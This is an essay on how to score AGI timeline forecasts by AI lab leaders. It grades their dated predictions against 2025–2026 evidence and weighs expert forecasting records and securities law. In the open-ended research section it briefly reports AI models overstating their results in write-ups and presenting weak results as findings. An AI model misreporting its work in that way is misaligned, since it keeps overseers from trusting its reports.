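A speaker who says AGI is two to three years away can honestly repeat the forecast if three years pass without it. Suppose the speaker thinks that AGI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough, and that in any year there is a 33% chance of its arriving if it hasn't already. The average wait is then 2.5 years, and the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5), which for three years is e^(−1.2), or 30%. Because the yearly chance never changes, the average wait from that point is still 2.5 years.

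Few speakers can use this excuse and still claim to have been confident that AGI would come in two to three years. If the chance of AGI is constant and "two to three years" is the average wait, there is a 55% probability that AGI comes within two years and only a 15% probability that it comes in the third. A speaker who meant this can't also have been 70% sure of the third year. Speaker A was 70% sure of it, and spread another 15% evenly over the ten years after that. If the three years have passed without AGI and A has learned nothing else, A should now say "some time in the next ten years".

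The excuse is also weaker for a smooth trend like the one Amodei relies on. Suppose the trend puts AGI 2.5 years away, with a standard deviation of six months. If AGI still hasn't come after three years, the expected remaining wait is about three months. Another "two to three years" forecast would mean that the trend had changed or that the speaker had misread it. Either can happen to a careful forecaster, but the forecaster should say which it was. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good model, because the group publishes dated revisions and explains the evidence and method changes behind them.

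Repeated extensions are much harder to excuse than a single one. The table gives the probability each forecaster would have assigned to a wait this long.

| Forecaster | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repeating the same forecast every three years | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Constant chance, average wait 2.5 years | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Constant chance, average wait 10 years | 74% | 55% | 41% |
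| B, who never changes the forecast | 91% | 71% | 29% |

If someone starts out thinking that average waits of 2.5 and ten years are equally plausible, they should put 71% on the longer average after three years without AGI, and 94% after nine. A speaker who still says "two to three years" after nine years needs a very good reason.

### Scoring before AGI arrives

Graders can start scoring before AGI arrives by asking every year whether it has arrived and scoring the probability that the forecaster gave to that year's answer. Over several years without AGI, the logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of the probabilities in the table above. After three such years, A's total is −1.90 and B's is −0.09.

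This doesn't punish anyone twice, because each new window is a new forecast that can raise or lower the total, while the penalty for the old one remains. If A leaves the original forecast alone and AGI comes in the seventh year, the yearly scores add up to −4.20, the same as before. If A starts a new window after the third year, the seventh year is the fourth year of the new forecast, and A's total is −6.10. The extension would have helped if AGI had come in the sixth year, when A would have had −2.25 with the new window and −4.20 without it.

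The grader should decide at the start how much each year will count toward the score, because a forecast such as "AGI by 2030" can come true at any time but can be proved false only at the end. Metaculus describes the same problem with a question about whether someone new will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster could start near 100%, lower the number later and hope for an early yes. To prevent this, Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zeros in the average score.

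Another approach is to score a forecaster's predictions about events that come sooner than AGI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also put only a 7% chance on AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI has since solved one, which gives him a logarithmic score of −2.66 on that forecast. But he had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth. It isn't obvious whether a forecaster's record on benchmarks or on the economy is the better guide to the accuracy of his AGI date.

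When a forecast comes with a detailed scenario, a grader can measure how fast events are following it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable developments in the AI 2027 scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. If that continued, two years of the scenario would take about three years and a month. Amodei and Anthropic published no such scenario, so Redwood Research drew one up. In it, research engineers would be working about five times as fast by September 2026, and AI would be doing virtually all research engineering by December. These checkpoints help show whether the forecast is on course, but they can't settle whether Anthropic was right, because Anthropic never agreed to them.

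### What a single date can't show

Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which a single event can't show. Wharton gives the example of the journalist David Leonhardt, who declared a forecast wrong because a law was upheld after the forecast gave that a 25% chance, even though events with a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time.

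Even ten events may not be enough to show whether a speaker is well calibrated. Suppose a speaker gives windows for ten AGI-like milestones and claims to be 70% sure of each, but each window really has a 50% chance of being right. There is still a 17% chance that at least seven will be right, which would make the speaker look well calibrated or even too cautious. It takes about 20 independent forecasts before the gap between 50% and 70% is twice the standard error, and AGI will arrive at most once.

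Hassabis gave at least eleven dated forecasts between May 2023 and October 2026, but the date AGI arrives will settle them all. If it arrives in 2029, several will come true together, and they shouldn't be counted as separate successes. Adding logarithmic scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* justifies only for independent events. It would be fairer to weight each forecast by how long it stood before the speaker replaced it, as Metaculus does, so that five interviews in one week don't count five times. Altman's and Amodei's forecasts don't add independent tests either, because they depend on the same progress in AI.

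A single date can still help to decide between two forecasts. AGI in the third year was 23 times as probable under A as under B, while AGI in the seventh was about nine times as probable under B as under A. Failure of the Anthropic forecast would be weaker evidence. Redwood gave failure a 94% probability and Anthropic, by assumption, gave it 50%, so the ratio would be only 1.9 to 1 in Redwood's favour. Someone who found the two views equally credible beforehand should then put about 65% on Redwood's. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio will be more than 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

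## Which of their dated predictions have come due, and how did they turn out?

To avoid cherry-picking, this section counts only public predictions by the three men or their companies with a final date no later than March 2027. Seven well-known predictions that qualify have come true or run out of time, and four more are close to their deadlines. Amodei's July 2023 warning that AI might enable large-scale bioterrorism in two to three years has also run out of time, but only an attack would show publicly whether it was right.

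Each prediction gets two verdicts, one strict and one generous. On the strict reading, the whole claim must have come true by the last date the forecaster gave, in the sense most listeners would have understood, and someone else must be able to confirm it. This reading also treats "may" and "could" as "probably". On the generous reading, the claim need only have come true somewhere, or in a narrower sense that the words allow.

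### An educated person for an hour

In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years, so by August 2026 at the latest, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. On a generous reading, he was right. His standard was only that the model "kind of sounds like" such a person, and most people who spend an hour asking a 2026 model about history, medicine or their taxes will find it at least as well educated as they are.

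The strict verdict is that nobody has shown it. A judge who was trying to catch the machine out could have used puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI's best model still scored under 8% in July 2026. Longer work is also a different matter from conversation, though the models improved enormously at that as well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives METR's figures for the length of task that a model completes half the time. They rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. (Jack Clark is one of Amodei's co-founders.)

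The more informative half of the forecast was that a model could pass this test without taking over most AI research or seriously changing the economy, and that has held up well.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

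He didn't say whose code he meant. But he was answering a question about jobs, and he then said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make design decisions and judge whether it was secure. Most listeners would have taken him to mean the code that programmers everywhere write for a living.

On that reading he was badly wrong. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) reported a similar figure in January 2026, about 20% to 40% at most businesses other than Anthropic. Fortune also gave the forecast's deadline as six to nine months, rather than six.

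Amodei defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic. In September 2025 he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

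Ryan Greenblatt examined this defence in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company.

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Greenblatt counted lines that engineers merged into a codebase that colleagues use or the company might deploy. He thought the share would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if he had included every script that someone ran once and threw away. He left out code that AI systems produce during training, since no employee would otherwise have written it. He did count work that employees could have done but wouldn't have bothered with, such as a web page for viewing experiment results.

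Because of that last category, the share can rise even if engineers hand over none of their existing work. If an engineer still writes her usual 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900 lines of charts and viewers, Claude has written 90% of the code. Greenblatt guessed that even a true 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive.

Greenblatt expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Even that may have been too early, since Anthropic put the share at "more than 80%" in June 2026 and would probably have said so if it had passed 90%. If the share was still below 90%, Anthropic was at least nine months behind the forecast.

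Strictly, the 90% forecast was wrong, though it could generously be called right for some teams at Anthropic. Greenblatt also tried to score it, taking the middle of Amodei's window, four and a half months, as Amodei's median. From this he inferred that Amodei gave a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That leaves 35% for what actually happened, a logarithmic score of −1.05. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. By this measure, Amodei's forecast was a clear miss but not a disastrous one. Greenblatt objected more to the claim that the forecast had come true than to the forecast itself.

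The best evidence for Amodei's twelve-month forecast comes from individual engineers. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported at the end of January that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. On a generous reading, then, the forecast came true early, at least for Cherny. It fails if it meant essentially all of the code in the world, because in June 2026, three months after the deadline, Amodei himself wrote that AI was writing *most* of the code at the major AI companies.

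### Agents that join the workforce

In "Reflections" (January 2025), Altman wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Read generously, the first part required only one agent working at one company. Altman was right by that standard, because people used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, for paid work.

The second half is harder to defend, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026, after Altman's deadline, the typical member of the company's research staff made only modest use of coding agents. Until June, all the agents together worked fewer hours than the human staff. Use then rose sharply, and by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If that is when agents began to change OpenAI's output materially, Altman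 was about half a year early about his own company, which builds the agents and whose staff had good reason to try them.

Other employers are unlikely to have moved faster. A year later, agents still could not simply take over an ordinary job. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had given six models real tasks from its own office. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Judged strictly, Altman's prediction was wrong, and he had admitted in August that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the economy.

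### The research intern

Altman announced two OpenAI research goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described them as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle entire projects by itself. The second goal isn't due until March 2028, but it helps in judging the first.

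On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

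The word "intern" is also vague. In August 2023, three years before OpenAI announced that it had built an AI intern, Amodei said that Claude felt like an intern in most areas. Patel had asked him what salary it would be worth as an employee.

Much of OpenAI's evidence shows how heavily its staff use agents rather than how good the agents are. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Staff also ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

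The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI had an AI system judge which of the researchers' requests the agents had completed, excluding those with unclear outcomes. Success rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI's definition allows for this, since an intern works under direction, but it suggests that a task of "a few days" still needed a lot of supervision. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

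OpenAI's staff regarded GPT-6 Astra as the intern, but Altman expected more of it. According to the TIME article that ИноСМИ translated, he told visitors that Astra would provide virtual colleagues able to work on tasks for long periods, and that it would be the first model to really invent something new. Three independent studies from 2026 help test these claims, though only one included Astra.

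### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the study that included Astra, supports OpenAI's claim about the intern fairly well. It was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. It used eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, did the programming and reported the results. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days.

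Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same programming model and limits. They compared the model with the expert who made the best attempt at each problem. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain amount. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier among the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

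These were well-defined tasks lasting several days, which almost exactly matches OpenAI's definition of an intern's work. They were also unusually tidy. When Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the problems to hide how models would be scored, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison is a little unfair to the model because the experts had worked on the original versions. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much a result varied from run to run and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

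The study doesn't support Altman's hope that Astra would invent things. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access compare 540 of the models' final submissions, including 30 from Astra, with the published literature. It found no truly new component in any of them. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, 92% of which were standard recipes or combinations of known parts. Five days and one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

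### Open-ended research

The other two studies set tasks closer to the 2028 goal, and the models did much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model, more money for computing, and full web access. The researchers behind each paper then reviewed what the agent wrote.

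The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

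Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues got nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, so the failures weren't limited to Claude.

Epoch AI set a narrower test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). A model had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the model had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully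 solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days and Jaffe and Sherburn gave theirs five, so the length of the work doesn't explain why one set of models failed and the other beat experts. The models in the open-ended tests were somewhat older, which may be part of the reason. The problems also differed in that agents in *TasteVal* knew what they had to improve and could check their scores, while agents writing papers had to decide what would count as an answer.

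OpenAI's two goals also differ in roughly the same way. On a generous reading, OpenAI met the intern goal on time, and the results for models of Astra's generation make this believable. But nobody outside the company has checked whether Astra meets the definition, so on a strict reading it remains unproven.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the automated researcher, and *TasteVal* offers evidence both for and against its arriving by March 2028, 15 months from now. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 32-fold by then. But Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used. That measure has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't sped up, so it would double about once by March 2028. Neither trend covers choosing which problem to work on, which a "legitimate AI researcher" would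 have to do.

### Isomorphic's first human trial

At the start of 2025, Hassabis hoped that drugs Isomorphic Labs had designed with AI would be in human trials by the end of the year. None were, and the target moved to the end of 2026. The forecast should be judged on Isomorphic's drugs alone, because other companies already had AI-designed drugs in trials when he made it.

The new date looks tight as well. 澎湃新闻 reported in October 2026 that Isomorphic had several candidate drugs for cancer and immune diseases in the studies that come before a trial application. The company still planned to submit its first application and start its first trial by the end of the year. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after applying before giving anyone the drug, so an application after 1 December would be too late for an American trial in 2026. Isomorphic could start in another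 country, where the rules are different.

The delay seems to come from having to make each compound and test whether it is safe, which a better model speeds up only a little, rather than from weak AI or a lack of money. Isomorphic reported in February that its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how a drug fits a protein, and in May it raised $2.1 billion.

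### Still open in December 2026

Four predictions have deadlines between now and the end of March. Isomorphic's will be the easiest to settle, because it depends only on whether a trial has a first patient by 31 December.

Altman's forecast of an internal system he would call AGI comes due on the same day. On the generous reading, an announcement from OpenAI would be enough. On the strict one, OpenAI would have to let outsiders test the system. They could take a few hundred paid tasks from many occupations, have both the system and people who do those jobs complete them, and ask judges to compare the results without knowing which was which. If the system won most of the comparisons across most kinds of work, it would have a good claim to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. The public version of Astra didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees in November, so the internal system would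 need to be considerably better.

Amodei's forecast about software developers falls due in January 2027. Kahn reported from Davos that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year. This is Kahn's paraphrase, which could easily have left out a "may", as people often did when repeating Amodei's forecast about code. The forecast is also about developers' work, so it could come true even if companies kept employing them.

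In March 2025, Amodei listed what programmers would still have to do: specify the program, make design decisions and judge security. He thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" too. His list is a good test of the forecast, which strictly requires that companies in general no longer need people for any of these tasks, though a generous reading requires this of only one serious software company. Even that looks unlikely by January, given how often OpenAI's researchers had to step in on tasks of less than a day.

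The last is Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Under Redwood's criteria, the forecast would be correct if AI does AI research without human help, and the vast majority of remote work, by July 2027. Amodei has said that everyone in Washington would know if powerful AI existed, and so far nobody there seems to think it does. In October 2025, Greenblatt's own median forecast for the full automation of research engineering at the leading company was around the start of 2032.

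In the same month that Anthropic sent its forecast to the government, Amodei publicly gave one that allowed more time. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four" years. That range runs from March 2027, when Anthropic's ends, to March 2029. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, it will fit Amodei's forecast but not Anthropic's.

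### Too early or too late?

The seventh prediction to have come due, which Altman made in 2025, held up better than the rest. He expected AI-assisted discovery to arrive in 2026. It had begun by late 2025, and the mathematical proofs in 2026 left no doubt.

| Prediction | Last date | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI passes for an educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Unproven | Right |
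| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong | Right on some Anthropic teams |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong | Right for some engineers |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | December 2025 | Wrong | Right about the first agents |
| Altman: AI-assisted discovery | December 2026 | Right, and early | Right |
| OpenAI: a research intern | September 2026 | Unproven | Right |
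| Hassabis: an Isomorphic drug in human trials | December 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |

All four of the predictions that fail on the strict reading named dates that were too early. This shows that the three men's short-range forecasts tend to be too early, but not that their forecasts in general are. Part of the pattern comes from counting only forecasts that have come due. These have near dates, which leave much more room to be too early than too late. Forecasts that turned out too cautious mostly have distant dates, so this rule excludes them. For example, Altman's timeline put major scientific breakthroughs in 2030, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would get.

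The predictions divide more clearly between ability and effect. Three of the seven were about what AI would be able to do (hold an educated conversation, help make discoveries and work as a research intern), and none of these has failed. The other four were about what people and companies would do with it, and on the strict reading all four failed. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone grouping the predictions now already knows how they turned out. But the forecast about code shows the same split within a single prediction, since AI wrote a far larger share of the code at Anthropic than at companies that could buy the same models.

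Amodei had given the reason himself in August 2023, when he told Patel about the "mysterious frictions" that slow companies down. But in March 2025 he forecast the code share as though those frictions would hardly matter.

A less flattering explanation for part of the gap is that two of the three ability predictions were not graded by independent judges. Outsiders can count lines of code and look up whether a clinical trial has begun, but OpenAI decided for itself that it had an intern. Those two predictions are still unproven on the strict reading, and they might look worse if independent judges had graded them. Outsiders can check the third, about discoveries in mathematics, if they have the training to follow a proof.

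## Should short forecasts from AI lab leaders be held to a stricter standard?

A stricter standard for the three men could mean scoring their forecasts more harshly, asking them to be more precise, or requiring stronger evidence before governments and investors act on the dates they predict. The last two are reasonable, within limits. Harsher scoring would probably make their forecasts less honest or less frequent.

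### What a harsher formula would do

Suppose graders used the Brier score but tripled the penalty whenever AGI failed to arrive by the forecast date. A leader who thinks AGI is 50% likely by 2029 would expect a penalty of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.5 if he said so. He would minimize his expected penalty, at 0.375, by saying 25%, half the probability he believes. Anyone who knew the rule would then have to work backwards from his forecast to recover his opinion.

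Tripling the penalty regardless of the outcome would avoid this, because he would again do best by answering honestly. But he could also refuse to answer. Someone who believes a probability *p* and states it expects an ordinary Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at 90%. Tripling raises these to 0.75 and 0.27. This gives people who are honestly unsure the most reason to stay silent, while someone who is wrongly certain expects almost no penalty and keeps talking. It seems better to grade everyone with the same proper scoring rule, which already penalizes a missed narrow window more than a missed wide one.

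### Why leaders should say more

The case for demanding more precision is much stronger. Leaders have information that outsiders lack, which makes their forecasts worth hearing but their reasoning hard to check. Altman named the end of 2026 while Astra was still unreleased. He could have said what the later system would have to do and who would test it without revealing trade secrets.

Their financial interest also makes their forecasts less informative, though it doesn't make them false. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years, then hears a leader predict it. If the leader would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the investor's estimate should rise to 69%. If commercial pressure raises that 10% to 60%, the estimate should rise only to 27%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a leader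 who commits himself to a test and a judge has more to lose by saying "three years" for effect.

Leaders also influence policy. Their remarks had already helped shape von der Leyen's speech about the EU budget before November 2026, when Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Whether Congress needs to act this year or this decade depends a great deal on how soon he thinks this could happen and how likely he thinks it is.

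A stricter standard is easier to ask of short forecasts, because someone who forecasts AGI by 2029 can name a test and an organisation that will probably still exist to run it. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of a forecast for 2070.

### When a date is partly a plan

The best argument against a stricter standard is that these men partly control what they forecast. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risks depend on what companies and governments choose to do. The date depends on those choices too. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters through a special share, although a trust whose members have no financial stake generally picks a majority of the board. If Amodei persuaded companies and governments to slow down and powerful AI came in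 2030, it would be perverse to mark him down for it, and it would be even worse if he hurried to make his forecast come true.

Leaders can deal with this by making the forecast conditional and voiding it if the condition fails. The condition needs to be specific, or they can use any delay as an excuse. For example, an industry-wide pause of six months should void a two-year forecast, but Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, which Häggström thought pitiful, should not.

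### How good are experts at this?

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives some reason to distrust expert forecasts. Over roughly two decades, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally to put probabilities on future events. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something. Across tens of thousands of forecasts, the experts did hardly better than random guessing and worse than simple formulas that extrapolated recent trends.

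Tetlock also found that experts whom the media consulted often were more overconfident than obscure ones. Part of the reason seems to be that people who explain everything with one big idea appeal to the media but forecast badly. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are very famous, and Amodei relies on one big idea, scaling. But scaling has so far been a fairly good guide for him, and lab leaders have unpublished data about AI and can influence its development, while Tetlock's experts had no such data about the Soviet Union and couldn't change its future.

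In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, a range that Herbert Simon's 20-year forecast also falls in. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had already passed were much like those still open. Someone who says 20 years seldom has to answer for it. The lab leaders give up that protection when they say "two to three years", so they deserve a little credit for saying it.

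People are also too optimistic about their own projects, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students how long they would need to finish their theses. The students' best guesses averaged 34 days, but they took an average of 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they expected to need only 49. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between early 2030 and the autumn of 2031, around the date he used to give. This isn't a reliable estimate, because people already know how to write a thesis but not how to build AGI.

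The same psychologists found the opposite error in observers, who overestimated how long somebody else would take to finish a task. Outsiders seem to have made a similar mistake about AI. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 answers that had come due. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

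| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

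The same people were far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so this wasn't general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the amount actually captured, and the experts' median was 60 times. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group was less accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, much as Tetlock's experts had been.

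These results undermine the assumption that believing a cautious outsider about AI is the safe choice. They don't show that lab leaders would have forecast better, because the comparison doesn't include them. They do suggest that an easy way to check any leader's date is to compare it with a simple extrapolation and ask him to explain the difference.

### Long forecasts

Forecasts that AGI is far off deserve the same scrutiny but seldom get it. "Not for decades" is also a confident claim about the next five years, though people tend to treat it as the modest answer. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will get a logarithmic score of −4.61, worse than the experts' −2.41. About 15% of the events that Tetlock's experts called impossible happened.

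Long forecasts can do harm too. A government that expects AGI in 2060 will have had no time to prepare if it arrives in 2030, which may be much worse than preparing too early. Sceptics aren't always disinterested either, since a professor may have spent a career on an approach to AI that the labs have abandoned. But their motives for bias are usually much weaker than a chief executive's, and few of them can affect when AGI arrives.

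A long forecast can't be scored for decades. A sceptic can get round this by also predicting what AI will be unable to do next year, as the tournament's benchmark questions in effect required. But even a good record on such questions is weaker evidence than one would hope, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views about the long-run risks. This is as much a problem for sceptics with good short-run records as it is for the labs.

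Sceptics should also say when they change their minds. Asking the same people the same question again makes it much easier to tell whether they have changed their opinion or only their wording. The institute did this in the eighth round of its standing panel, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, when it asked panellists again about a question from the first round, in the summer of 2025.

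### What American law requires

American securities law already sets a lenient standard for executives' forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies, and the people who speak for them, a "safe harbour" from investors' suits over forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. A company can rely on meaningful warnings that accompany the forecast, or on the investors' failure to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, either is enough, so good warnings can protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it.

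Congress excluded some statements from the safe harbour, including those a company makes in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A company that doesn't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can't use it. The safe harbour also applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still bring its own case.

Courts also dismiss suits over optimistic statements that are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. Hassabis's "foothills of the singularity" would almost certainly count as puffery, but "two to three years" might not. An executive who makes the more specific, useful forecast therefore takes the greater legal risk, roughly the opposite of what a good forecasting standard should encourage.

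Many forecasts are also opinions. The leading case on liability for opinions is the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, which held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The speaker can still be liable if he didn't hold the opinion, if it contained a false fact, or if it was misleading because he left out facts about its basis.

### Musk's self-driving dates

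Investors tested these rules by suing Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, over what he and the company had told them between February 2019 and February 2023. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla's cars would have all the features of full self-driving that year and predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla did not begin carrying paying passengers in its own robotaxis until June 2025, in one city and with an employee in each car.

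Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that most of the statements fell within the safe harbour, were too general to sue over, or weren't false when Musk or Tesla made them. Musk had made nearly $34 billion in profit selling Tesla shares during those four years, but according to Insurance Journal (2024), this didn't convince her that he had cashed out at other shareholders' expense.

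The investors appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Eight of the disputed statements were about timing, and the judges thought at least four were clearly opinions. The investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved his own dates. Tesla had told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which is also how Amodei arrives at his AGI forecasts.

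The judges didn't think Musk's financial motive was enough to show fraudulent intent. He had sold shares after the bad news came out, and he also needed money to buy Twitter. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned also counted in his favour. The judges refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

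The decision isn't binding precedent, and the judges did not decide whether an earlier SEC settlement had disqualified Tesla from the safe harbour. It is still useful to Tesla, which by April 2026 was asking a court to dismiss a newer investor suit because the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026).

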